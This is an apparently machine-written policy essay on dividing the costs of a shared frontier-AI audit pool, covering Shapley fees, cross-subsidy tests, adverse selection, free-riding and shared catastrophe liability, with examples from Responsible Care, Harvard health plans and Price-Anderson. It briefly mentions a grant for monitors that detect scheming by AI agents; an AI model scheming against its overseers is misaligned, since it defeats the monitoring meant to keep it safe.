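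The overpayment and the shortfall match because the two tests are equivalent when the fees exactly cover the total cost, as Young (1985) explains in *Cost Allocation*. If the total cost is C, a group pays F in fees, and serving everyone outside the group costs R, then everyone else pays C − F. They pass the stand-alone test if C − F is no more than R. Rearranged, F must be at least C − R, which is what the pool would save without the group. So one group passes the incremental test exactly when everyone else passes the stand-alone test. A designer can use whichever test is easier to calculate, but has to check every group. With five members that means 30 groups, not counting all five together.

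The equivalence holds only if the fees add up to the total cost. Suppose a foundation pays $20 million toward E's audit and E pays only its $4 million share of the common costs. No group of members overpays, so the pool passes the stand-alone test. But E pays much less than the $20 million it adds to the total cost, because the foundation, rather than the other members, is subsidising it.

Thirty years after his original article, Faulhaber (2005) wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* that others had often misunderstood and misapplied these tests. For an audit pool, I expect the stand-alone cost to be the hardest number to estimate, since nobody can observe what an audit outside the pool would have cost.

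An established evaluator such as METR already has staff and tests, so it might audit A for much less than $22 million. The less A would have to pay for an audit outside the pool, the less of the shared cost the pool can charge A.

### The Shapley value

The tests rule out bad fees, but more than one set of fees can pass. In the example, members could divide the $20 million of shared costs in any way, even by charging all of it to A, and the fees would still pass. The Shapley value is a standard way to choose one division.

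If the members join one at a time and each pays what it adds to the bill, their payments depend on the order. If the order is C, A, E, B, D, then C pays $25 million, because it needs the shared tests and nobody has paid for them yet. A then pays $2 million, E $20 million, B $3 million and D $10 million. This is unfair to C, which happened to go first. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging each member's payment over all possible orders.

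Each of the five members comes first in a fifth of the 120 possible joining orders, so each pays its own cost plus a fifth of $20 million. The last column of the table shows the resulting payments of $6, 7, 9, 14 and 24 million.

Its classic use is dividing the cost of an airport runway. A large plane needs a longer runway than a small one, but both use the first stretch. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Under this rule, all landings share the cost of a runway long enough for the smallest planes. Landings by larger planes share the cost of the next stretch, and so on, until only the largest planes pay for the last one.

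Young gives figures for Birmingham airport in 1968–69. A runway for the Boeing 707 cost about 79% more per year than one for the smallest plane, the Fokker Friendship, but the Boeing's charge per landing was 33 times the Fokker's (£162.24 against £4.86). The gap was this large because the cost of the last stretch of runway was divided among only the Boeing's 22 landings, while more than 13,500 landings shared the cost of the first.

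An audit pool can have the same structure if only some members need the expensive equipment. Suppose that $10 million of the shared cost in the example pays for a secure facility that only D and E use. All five members would split the other $10 million, at $2 million each, and D and E would pay an extra $5 million each for the facility. The fees for A to E would then be $4, 5, 7, 17 and 27 million. If all five split the facility equally instead, A, B and C would pay $22 million together, although they could run their own pool without the facility for $20 million.

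The Shapley value also gives members a reason to become cheaper to audit. If E fixes its faults faster and its individual cost falls from $20 million to $15 million, its fee falls by the full $5 million. It would save only $1 million with an equal split and $250,000 with a split by revenue. More generally, Young proved that among methods that treat identical members alike and exactly cover the cost, only the Shapley value guarantees that a member's fee won't rise when it adds the same or less to the cost of every possible group.

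The Shapley value passes Faulhaber's tests whenever a member adds less cost the more members are already there, as in the example, but it can fail them otherwise. Good evaluators are scarce, so an extra member could force the pool to hire a second team at a higher price. In one of Young's examples, each of three members would pay 6 alone, any two would pay 7 together, and all three would pay 11. No division of the 11 passes the tests, because each pair would have to pay at most 7, which limits the total to 10.5. A pool with costs like these would need outside money or fewer members.

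The other complication is whether to count developers or models. The runway rule counts landings rather than airlines, so a pool could similarly count models. If A had six models and the others had one each, A would then pay $12 million of the shared cost instead of $4 million. Which is fairer can't be settled mathematically. Counting models fits better if each model uses the shared tests separately, but developers might then present several models as one.

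### Large to small, or clean to risky

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Those companies pay most of its costs through a fee that depends only on their size. Under PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, a company's share is its market value divided by the total for all paying companies, with investment funds counted at a tenth of their value. Companies worth $75 million or less and funds worth $500 million or less pay nothing.

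For 2026, public companies and funds owe $280.3 million of the PCAOB's accounting support fee, and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Large companies pay most of the fee. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit* reported that in the fee's early days, the 1,000 largest companies were to pay 87% of the total, while just under two-thirds of companies were to pay $1,000 or less. As with the AI Assessment Fund, a company's record doesn't affect what it pays.

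Unlike the split by revenue, the PCAOB fee divides only a shared cost, the oversight of auditors, according to company size. Each company still pays for its own audit. If the invented pool did the same, with each member paying its individual cost plus a share of the $20 million shared cost based on revenue, the fees would be $10, 9, 8, 12 and 21 million, which pass both tests. Large members can therefore pay more toward the shared costs without subsidising anyone in Faulhaber's sense.

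When a pool divides the whole bill by size, as the levy on capital spending would, large members subsidise small ones, and clean members may also subsidise risky ones. These two subsidies are hard to tell apart in the example because E is both the smallest member and the most expensive.

Suppose $12 million of E's individual cost is incident follow-up and the other $8 million is ordinary testing. Without the incidents, the total would be $48 million and E's 5% share would be $2.4 million, which is $5.6 million less than the cost it adds. With the incidents, the gap is $17 million, so about a third of E's subsidy comes from being small and two-thirds from its safety record. Without E's incidents, A would pay $19.2 million, which is less than its stand-alone cost, but the incidents push its fee above that cost.

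A pool that wants to help small developers but not risky ones could charge E the $12 million directly and split the other $48 million by revenue. E would then pay $14.4 million in total, and A would pay $19.2 million. This split still fails Faulhaber's tests, but the remaining subsidy goes to small members.

American drug regulation uses both kinds of fee. The Food and Drug Administration charges companies that mix drugs in bulk for hospitals and clinics a yearly fee, with a discount for small businesses. A company also pays a reinspection fee if inspectors find problems that require another visit (Lachman Consultants, *503B Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027*, 2026).

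### When a subsidy is worth paying

A subsidy may be justified. In Young's book, Nicolas Curien finds that businesses in France subsidised household and coin telephones, and concludes that political and social aims may matter more than avoiding subsidies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges developers of advanced reactors a reduced rate of $154 an hour. The standard rate in its proposal for 2026 was $336, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026).

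The best reason for a subsidy in an AI audit pool is probably to keep a risky developer under scrutiny. Suppose E refuses to pay more than $15 million. The other four would pay $40 million for their own pool if E left, and $45 million if it stayed at $15 million. Keeping E would therefore cost them $5 million, or $1.25 million each on average. That could be cheap if the auditors find a fault that would otherwise have caused a serious accident. But much of the benefit would go to the public, so there's a good case for a government or foundation to pay the $5 million instead.

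The form of the subsidy also affects E's incentive to cut its audit costs. If the pool takes a fixed $5 million off E's bill, E still saves a full dollar for every dollar it cuts. If the pool instead pays a quarter of E's audit costs, E saves only 75 cents, and its subsidy grows automatically if another incident raises those costs. A fixed amount with an end date is safer, and it should appear as a separate item in the accounts so that the other members can see what they are paying for.

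## Predicting who will join and who will leave

A voluntary pool can subsidise a risky member only while the other members choose to stay and pay. A flat fee overcharges the members that cost least to audit, so they have the most reason to leave. When they do, the fee rises for everyone else, and the members that are next cheapest to audit may leave too. This is called adverse selection, and its best-known explanation uses the market for second-hand cars as an example.

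### Akerlof's lemons

The owner of a used car knows whether it's a bad one (a "lemon"), but a buyer usually can't tell. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of the best cars don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars withdraw too.

In dollars, his example could have cars worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, with each car worth 50% more to a buyer. If all the cars were for sale, the average one would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer. But at a price of $1,500, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them, so the average car on sale is worth only $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer. At $1,125 more owners drop out, and this continues until nobody trades, even though buyers value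 every car more than its owner does.

An audit pool is more like an insurer than a car market, because the cost of its service depends on who buys it. Akerlof argued that Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance because each price increase drove away the healthiest customers, so the price never caught up with the cost. In a 1956 survey he cites, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Higher costs alone don't explain the gap, since men over 65 had slightly lower average medical expenses than men aged 55 to 64 ($77 against $88). However, the survey can't rule out lower incomes as an explanation.

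Before any audit, a developer's staff also know things that the pool doesn't, such as how many near misses they have had and how messy their records are. If the pool has to set fees first, it will charge something close to the average, which is a bargain for the developers with the most near misses and the messiest records. A good first audit would give the pool much of this information, so the problem should be worst when a developer joins.

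The pool's managers may also know that one member costs ten times as much as another but be unable to charge it more, perhaps because the founding agreement sets equal fees. The cheaper members still leave. Better audits wouldn't help, because the managers already have the information but aren't allowed to use it.

Since audit costs follow safety records only loosely, the members that leave won't always be the clean ones.

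### Five equal fees

In the invented pool, developers A to E have individual costs of $2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 million, and they share another $20 million in costs. With equal fees of $12 million, no developer gains by leaving on its own, since even A would pay $22 million outside the pool.

A, B, C and D could still leave together. Without E they would pay $10 million each instead of $12 million. They would have no reason to split further, since A, B and C would also pay $10 million each without D, and A and B alone would pay $12.5 million each. E would pay $40 million on its own, so it should be willing to renegotiate. If E paid between $20 million and $40 million, all five developers would be better off together than after a split.

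Now suppose the shared costs are only $2 million. The total cost is then $42 million, and each member's equal fee is $8.4 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if the member that is cheapest to audit leaves each year.

| Members | Equal fee | Who leaves | Its cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 8.4 | A | 4 |
| B, C, D, E | 10 | B | 5 |
| C, D, E | 12.3 | C | 7 |
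| D, E | 16 | D | 12 |
| E | 22 | | 22 |

The collapse could be faster than this, because B and C would also save money by leaving in the first year. D gains from the pool at first, paying $8.4 million for an audit that would cost it $12 million alone, and leaves only because the others have gone. After the collapse, the five developers spend $50 million in total on audits that cost $42 million in the pool. They spend the extra $8 million repeating the same $2 million of shared work four more times.

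Shared costs hold a pool together because a member that leaves has to pay them alone. In this example, A gains by leaving if shared costs are below $7.5 million. With shared costs of $8 million, A would pay $9.6 million in the pool and $10 million outside, so it stays, and so does everyone else. At $7 million, A would pay $9.4 million inside and $9 million outside, so it leaves. The fee then rises to $11.25 million, and B, C and D leave in turn. A small drop in shared costs can therefore break up the whole pool.

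Keeping a group from leaving requires much higher shared costs. A to D would do better without E unless the shared costs were above $60 million. If a pool charges equal fees and has one very expensive member, the others will probably discuss continuing without that member, though excluding a rival could lead to an antitrust complaint.

A pool can't keep its members by spending more on shared work that nobody needs, because a member that left wouldn't replace that work. It can also lose members to a cheaper outside evaluator. If an evaluator offered each developer the equivalent of the $20 million of shared work for $9 million, A would pay $11 million outside the pool and $12 million inside it. A would therefore leave, and the other members would follow in turn.

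The pool with $2 million of shared costs collapses because all members pay an equal fee. If each member paid its individual cost plus $400,000, A would pay $2.4 million instead of the $4 million it would pay alone. Every other member would also save $1.6 million, so no member would have a reason to leave.

All of this assumes that a developer would buy the same audit elsewhere. That's fair where a law requires an audit, as in Illinois. Where no law does, a developer can skip the audit and pay nothing, so A has to believe that membership is worth $12 million to it in sales, trust or safer models. E also has to believe that membership is worth the price, and it has more to fear from what the auditors might publish.

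### When the risky stay away

A strict audit can therefore produce the opposite selection. If auditors publish serious faults and the pool expels members that don't fix them, a developer with a lot to hide may stay out even when the fee is a bargain. The members have few serious faults and are cheap to audit, but the developer that most needs an audit doesn't get one.

Outsiders may treat a developer's decision to stay out as evidence about its safety. Imagine ten developers with safety grades from 1 to 10, each known only to the developer itself. If none of them joins, outsiders assume that each is average, a 5.5. The developer with a 10 gains by joining and letting auditors publish its grade. The average of the remaining nine is then 5, so the 9 joins too, then the 8, and so on until only the 1 is left, with nothing to gain by joining. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) has a version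 in which buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is bad for his product. Sanford Grossman independently reached a similar result that year.

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) set out two conditions for this to work: the company must always have the information and be known to have it, and disclosure must cost nothing. Audits of frontier AI meet neither condition, so a pool still needs to worry about risky developers staying out.

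How many developers join depends heavily on the membership fee. Suppose each grade is worth $1 million in extra contracts and membership costs $3 million. Joining raises the top developer's standing from 5.5 to 10, a gain of $4.5 million, so it joins. The developers with a 9 and an 8 also join, gaining $4 million and $3.5 million. The developer with a 7 would gain exactly $3 million, the same as the fee, so it has no reason to join. Seven developers stay out, and outside observers treat them all as 4s because they can't distinguish the fairly safe 7 from the 1. With a fee of $1 million, only the bottom three would stay out. Overcharging clean developers therefore also makes a developer's absence less informative.

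A developer may also not know how safe its models are. Audits are partly meant to find faults that the developer has missed, and a company that has never looked for them isn't hiding anything. This gives a developer that expects bad news a reason to avoid testing, because it can then honestly say that it knows of no problem.

In practice, developers also have innocent reasons to stay out. Of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have already given outside evaluators access to internal models, while Nvidia and SpaceX have only promised to hire an auditor. None of the six is Chinese. The accord was probably never open to DeepSeek, for example, so its absence doesn't suggest that it has something to hide. DeepSeek has also published the weights of its models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with enough computing power can test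 them without its consent, although they can't see how it trained them or what it keeps in-house.

Once all six companies have an auditor, outsiders will have to compare the terms of their audits. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that the best practice at the time reached only the lowest of their four assurance levels, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments involving confidential information. Milgrom's reasoning could apply here too, since customers might ask why a developer limited an evaluator to one narrow question. But they can only ask if the pool publishes the scope of each audit, including what the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

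### Who joined Responsible Care

The closest real case with good data is Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme in the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

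King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the result with the level expected for a plant of that size in that part of the industry.

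Firms that were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members, as were larger firms, firms with well-known names, firms more focused on chemicals and firms in dirtier parts of the industry. Relative emissions, which measure how dirty a firm was compared with what was expected, had a correlation of only 0.08 with membership, compared with 0.30 for size. Of these factors, only focus had a weaker correlation. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

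King and Lenox found no sign of the second half of Akerlof's story, in which clean firms leave to protect their reputations and dirty firms join in large numbers. The firms that left Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 were themselves dirtier than the firms outside it. The programme attracted somewhat dirty firms at the start, and its membership then stayed much the same.

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggests why the better firms put up with this. Large companies that mostly make chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, suffer most when the public distrusts the industry, so they gain from the programme even if others do little. A small, clean firm has less to gain and might harm its reputation by joining. This suggests that in an AI pool, large developers may stay even when they overpay, and the fee is more likely to drive away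 small, careful ones.

The study doesn't examine membership fees, so it is evidence about who wants a public label, not who will pay for an audit. It still shows that a label with no checks behind it can appeal to firms with poor records. Lenox compares the label to insurance because a member that has an accident can cite the programme as proof that it wasn't negligent.

Expulsion may change who joins. Lenox describes a study he did with Jennifer Nash of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, while the less successful ones had none. Lenox calls this explanation speculation, and four programmes are too few to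 confirm it, since they differed in many other ways. But it fits the theory, and an audit pool could easily act on it by writing its grounds for expulsion into the first agreement.

### Selection or lower effort

A pool may have a poor record because it attracted risky developers or because its members became careless after joining (moral hazard). A better fee or entry test can address the first problem, while closer monitoring and penalties can address the second.

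In the five-developer pool, a member's departure and a rise in another member's cost can increase the average by the same amount. The average individual cost is $8 million. If A leaves, the average rises to $9.5 million, although no developer has changed. If A stays and E has so many incidents that its cost rises from $20 million to $27.5 million, the average is also $9.5 million. A manager who looks only at the average can't tell which happened, but could find out by comparing each remaining member's cost with its cost the previous year.

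Researchers have had more trouble separating adverse selection from lower effort in Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than comparable non-members. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members reduced their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while for members it rose by only about 2. Members may have made less effort, or firms that found it hard to clean up may have been more likely to join. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few firms had joined or left during the period, so this second comparison relied on little data.

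In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a cleverer way to isolate the effect of joining. When a company joins the programme, all its plants become members. If Dow is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member. The pressure in New Jersey should affect the Louisiana plant's pollution only through that membership. They could therefore compare plants that were members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution with similar plants outside the programme.

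An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership didn't reduce pollution relative to the number of employees, and by some estimates it raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9%. The final version, published in 2013 with more plants, put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%. The method assumes that one plant's circumstances don't affect another's pollution, but a company might learn something in New Jersey and use it in Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical tests for this kind of problem.

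The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates are reductions, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

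One possible explanation is that an explosion costs the company money and attracts wide attention, while slightly higher emissions go largely unnoticed. If so, members of an AI pool might take more care over incidents that reach the news and less over faults that only an auditor would find. Joining does not necessarily make a developer careless about everything.

Outside checks don't automatically fix the problem. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification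 could still have had a benefit too small for these studies to detect.

Part of the reason may be that the codes, according to King and Lenox, told companies which functions to perform and which specialists to employ, but not how much pollution to allow. A certifier could confirm all of that at a plant that still polluted heavily. An AI audit that only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework would have the same weakness.

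### Harvard's health plans

The clearest example of clean members leaving over price comes from Harvard. *Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, by Cutler and Zeckhauser, explains that people tend to choose more generous insurance plans when they expect higher medical bills. For years Harvard hid the effect of this from its employees by paying more toward the expensive plans. In the mid-1990s it began to contribute the same amount to every plan, so anyone who wanted a more generous one had to pay the whole difference.

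*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) used the employees' choices to show that healthier people moved to cheaper plans, which left the generous plan with sicker members and higher costs per person. Its premium rose, more people left, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

In their 1996 working paper, Cutler and Reber estimated that a 1% rise in a plan's price cut enrolment by about 2% in the short run. Once selection had pushed the price up further, the total response was three times as large. A pool that raises its fee by 5% and loses only one member in the first year may therefore still lose more in later years.

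The reform left Harvard better off. Competition between the plans cut its premiums by 5 to 8%, while the loss from people ending up in the wrong plans was 2 to 4% of previous spending. But Harvard's savings came from the insurers' profits, so the reform was a net loss for society as a whole.

Harvard's old subsidy had kept the expensive plan going, and a foundation grant could do the same for an AI audit pool. But if the grant covers E's shortfall for three years and then stops, A to D will suddenly have to cover it, so the pool should phase in a higher fee for E before the grant ends.

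The comparison with health insurance is weaker for pools that offer a choice between deep and shallow audits. Sick employees want the generous plan because it pays for more treatment, but risky developers may want the shallow audit because it finds fewer problems, in which case the deep audit would attract the safer developers. But if the deep option also includes free investigation of incidents, developers that expect incidents will choose it. Its price could then rise and drive out safer members until the pool stops offering it, as happened with Harvard's generous plan.

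### Warning signs

A pool's managers can watch for adverse selection before members start to leave in numbers. Most of the information is already in the pool's accounts:

- The average individual cost rises, but the members that stayed cost about the same as before. In the collapsing pool above, the average goes from $8 million to 9.5, 11.7, 15 and finally 20 million, without any developer becoming more expensive.
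- The fee for the cheapest member approaches what an outside evaluator would charge it. The managers should get a real quote every year instead of estimating the price themselves.
- Developers apply shortly after a serious incident, or just before a release that they expect to cause trouble.
- Members stay but take their easiest models elsewhere, so the pool's share of difficult work grows. Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook that treats the freedom to choose how much to buy as a source of adverse selection in its own right.
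- Applicants withdraw after they learn what the auditors will want to see. This suggests that the audit is deterring risky developers, though some may have a genuine problem with secrecy.

The average cost can also rise without adverse selection. More capable models cost more to test, which would raise every member's bill at about the same time, whereas selection changes the average mainly when a member joins or leaves. Managers should keep the records of former members because they need them to tell the two causes apart.

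If members had to give a year's notice before leaving, the pool could offer A a lower fee before B, C and D had to decide whether to follow. The notice period shouldn't be much longer than that, because a developer that fears being locked in with an expensive member may never join.

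## Preventing free-riding inside and outside the pool

A developer outside the pool can free-ride by running the pool's published tests, and it benefits if other developers' audits make customers and governments less nervous about AI. Members can free-ride too. One might cut its own testing because the pool's auditors will probably find the faults. Another might pay its fee but give the auditors no data and nobody to talk to. These problems need separate remedies, since making an outsider pay a levy doesn't make it answer the auditors' questions.

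### Who pays for a test that everyone can use

Suppose every $1 million spent on shared tests is worth $0.3 million to each of the five developers, whether or not they paid. Together they gain $1.5 million, so the money is well spent. But a developer that pays the $1 million alone gets back only $0.3 million, so none will do it. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if several developers each pay $1 million.

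| Number that pay | Net gain for each payer | Gain for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | |

If all five developers pay for the tests, each gains $0.5 million. But whatever the others do, a developer is $0.7 million better off not paying. If only four pay, each of them gains $0.2 million and the fifth gains $1.2 million. If nothing binds them, each will wait for the others and nobody will pay.

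A minimum-participation clause, under which nobody pays unless enough others do, can discourage free-riding. If the clause requires all five developers to pay, one that refuses ends the project and loses its own $0.5 million. The clause is easy to write, but it gives every developer a veto. One of them could demand that the others cover part of its share, knowing that they would lose $2 million between them if it refused to join.

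The threat to cancel is also hard to believe. If E refuses, the other four would still gain $0.2 million each by going ahead, so they would probably waive the clause, and E knows this. A clause that requires four payers is more credible, because three payers would lose money by going ahead and so would stop. But it lets one developer avoid paying, and all five will want to be that developer.

A compulsory levy like the one in New York's RAISE Act stops developers from benefiting from the tests without paying. But it requires a law, and it charges developers regardless of what the tests are worth to them. If a developer valued each $1 million of tests at $0.1 million, it would pay $1 million and get $0.5 million of value from $5 million of tests.

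The pool could instead reserve some benefits for members. In the example, the fifth developer will join only if staying out is worth less than $0.5 million, so the pool would have to withhold almost 60% of the $1.2 million in benefits that the developer now gets free. The pool can withhold unpublished test questions, trained evaluators and the public mark, but it can't stop outsiders from benefiting when the public trusts AI more.

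Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks. Researchers can't criticise a test they can't see, and developers outside the pool, who may need the test most, can't use it. But a published test becomes less informative once developers have trained their models on its questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions and keep the rest for members.

Selling access to outsiders would recover some of the cost, but probably not all of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a similar case, where one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for the benefit to its customers. The analysis covers only everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice, but a pool that negotiates fees for its tests could underinvest in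 them for the same reason.

### Why some firms pay anyway

The contribution game is too pessimistic about some real industries. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) examines why firms stay in a voluntary programme that others can exploit, using ten years of data from the chemical industry. Members might get something that outsiders don't, or they might want to preserve an institution that helps the whole industry. The evidence from at least one prominent programme fits the second explanation.

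In his earlier paper on Responsible Care, Lenox describes the free-riders as mostly small firms or firms that made few chemicals. He speculates that the public hardly cared about their absence, so it didn't threaten the programme. Much like the four payers in the example, a critical number of firms kept the programme going even though each would have done better by free-riding.

This is encouraging for an AI pool if only small developers stay out, but less so if one of the largest does. Responsible Care had at least 130 member firms, so losing one made little difference. If one developer left a pool of five, the pool could lose a fifth of its money and perhaps the member most likely to cause an accident.

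Reserved benefits may also matter less than in the example, because large developers may pay mainly out of fear of what would happen if the pool collapsed. Lenox cites a theoretical study in which some firms join as long as membership costs them less than the regulation or public pressure they would otherwise face. Andrew King, his co-author on Responsible Care, likewise concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from outside organisations. If so, a government that rules out regulating AI would make a voluntary pool harder to sustain.

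### What the AI Safety Fund raised

Rival developers have jointly funded the AI Safety Fund, though it pays for research rather than audits. Its funders are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. At the launch, OpenAI expected other partners to add to the initial pledges, but more than two years later the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* still gave the total as "$10 million+". Neither source breaks down the total by funder, so it's unclear whether the four companies paid equal amounts or how much came from philanthropy.

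The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million, or roughly half a million each. Reviewers chose them from over 100 proposals. Grants went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, to SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and to the University of Illinois to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

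These projects are much like the shared tests in the example, because any developer can use what the researchers publish. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord but aren't among the fund's named contributors. That doesn't prove they are free-riding, since they may pay for their own safety research.

However, the entire fund is only about as large as the lowest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for a single company. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund independently, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then. The fund therefore no longer has the separation from industry that made it a useful precedent for an audit pool.

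### Members that leave the testing to the pool

Compulsory fees won't stop a member from leaving its own testing to the pool's auditors. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping some of its usual tests before an audit. The auditors then spend an extra $5 million finding and tracing faults that the developer would have caught. If the pool's five members split this cost equally, the developer pays only $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. The other four pay $1 million each, and the group loses $3 million overall.

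If all five members do this, each saves $2 million but pays $5 million more in fees, leaving it $3 million worse off. No member gains by going back to careful testing on its own, because it would spend $2 million to cut its fee by $1 million.

If the pool splits costs by revenue, small developers have the most to gain from skipping tests. A has 40% of the revenue, so it would pay $2 million of the extra $5 million and gain nothing. E has 5%, so it would pay $250,000 and gain $1.75 million.

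The simplest remedy is to charge each member for its own audit. A developer that skips the tests then pays the full $5 million to save $2 million. If the members won't agree to that, a smaller direct charge could be enough. If the developer is charged $1.25 million directly and all members split the remaining $3.75 million equally, the developer pays $2 million in total, the same amount it saved. But the pool will rarely know how much a member saved, so charging the full cost is safer.

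A charge for repeat tests is a narrower version of this. The common budget could cover one standard test of each model, and the member would pay for further rounds if the model fails. This gives developers a reason to fix obvious faults before the auditors arrive, but also a reason to delay a retest or dispute the fault. Fees based on past record can create similar problems. Offering one free retest for any fault the member fixes promptly would help.

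The pool could also require members to run their own tests first and hand over the results. Auditors would then repeat a sample of those tests. If the auditors easily find faults that a developer's tests missed, the developer probably didn't try hard. The auditors would also need to test some areas that the developer hadn't, or the developer could steer them away from its weak spots.

Leaving work to the pool can lower total costs. If a developer saves $6 million by dropping a test that the pool can run for $5 million, the group saves $1 million. But one team then examines the model instead of two, which is a bad trade if the test is for something like biological weapons.

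### Members that hold back data and staff

A member can pay its full fee and still contribute very little to the audit. Auditors need internal documents, saved versions of models and conversations with engineers, who would usually rather work on the next release. If the auditors sit idle for weeks waiting for training records, the pool still pays their salaries. If the delay costs $500,000 and five members split the cost equally, the member that caused it pays only $100,000.

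Withholding data also makes the shared tests worse. Details of an incident at one developer could help the pool write a test that protects all five, but that developer has to do the work of sharing them and risks embarrassment.

The usual remedy is a clause in the founding agreement that requires members to give auditors access. It could list the records and model versions that members must provide, name the staff who will answer questions, and set a deadline of perhaps ten working days. A member that missed the deadline would pay for the auditors' waiting time. Members that contribute useful incident data or tests could get a credit against their fees.

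Access duties take up members' staff time and increase the risk of leaks. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure sandboxes, sealed computing environments where assessors can work without exposing a company's secrets. These tools might address some objections about secrecy, but they can't replace a conversation with the engineer who trained the model.

Enforcing such duties is hard. Lenox describes how New England lobster fishers punish neighbours who overfish by cutting the buoys off their traps, but companies can't legally destroy a rival's property or organise a boycott. A member of a voluntary scheme can also escape any penalty by leaving. A deposit would help, because a member that left to avoid a penalty would lose it. But Lenox warns that fines between competitors can raise antitrust concerns, so the pool's independent managers should decide when to keep a deposit.

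### Sharing the bill for a catastrophe

Audit costs are tiny compared with the damage a serious accident could cause. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making developers share the cost of that damage too. If one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest.

Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, its models' parameter counts and its AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps founding a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. A shared audit pool would fit easily into such an agreement.

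Friedman models the proposal on state guaranty associations. When an American insurer fails, the association pays customers' claims up to a limit and bills the surviving insurers. He takes the idea of risk-based shares from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits.

American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits their liability for accidents. They must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors split the excess through retrospective premiums, which fall due only after an accident. Congress added this second layer in 1975. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme of this kind for AI.

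The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that owners pay equal amounts per reactor into the scheme's second layer, up to about $158 million for each accident and $24.7 million in any one year. With 95 reactors, that layer could raise about $15 billion. After an accident that caused $2 billion in damage, owners would pay $15.8 million per reactor toward this layer, as much for the safest reactor as for the one that failed.

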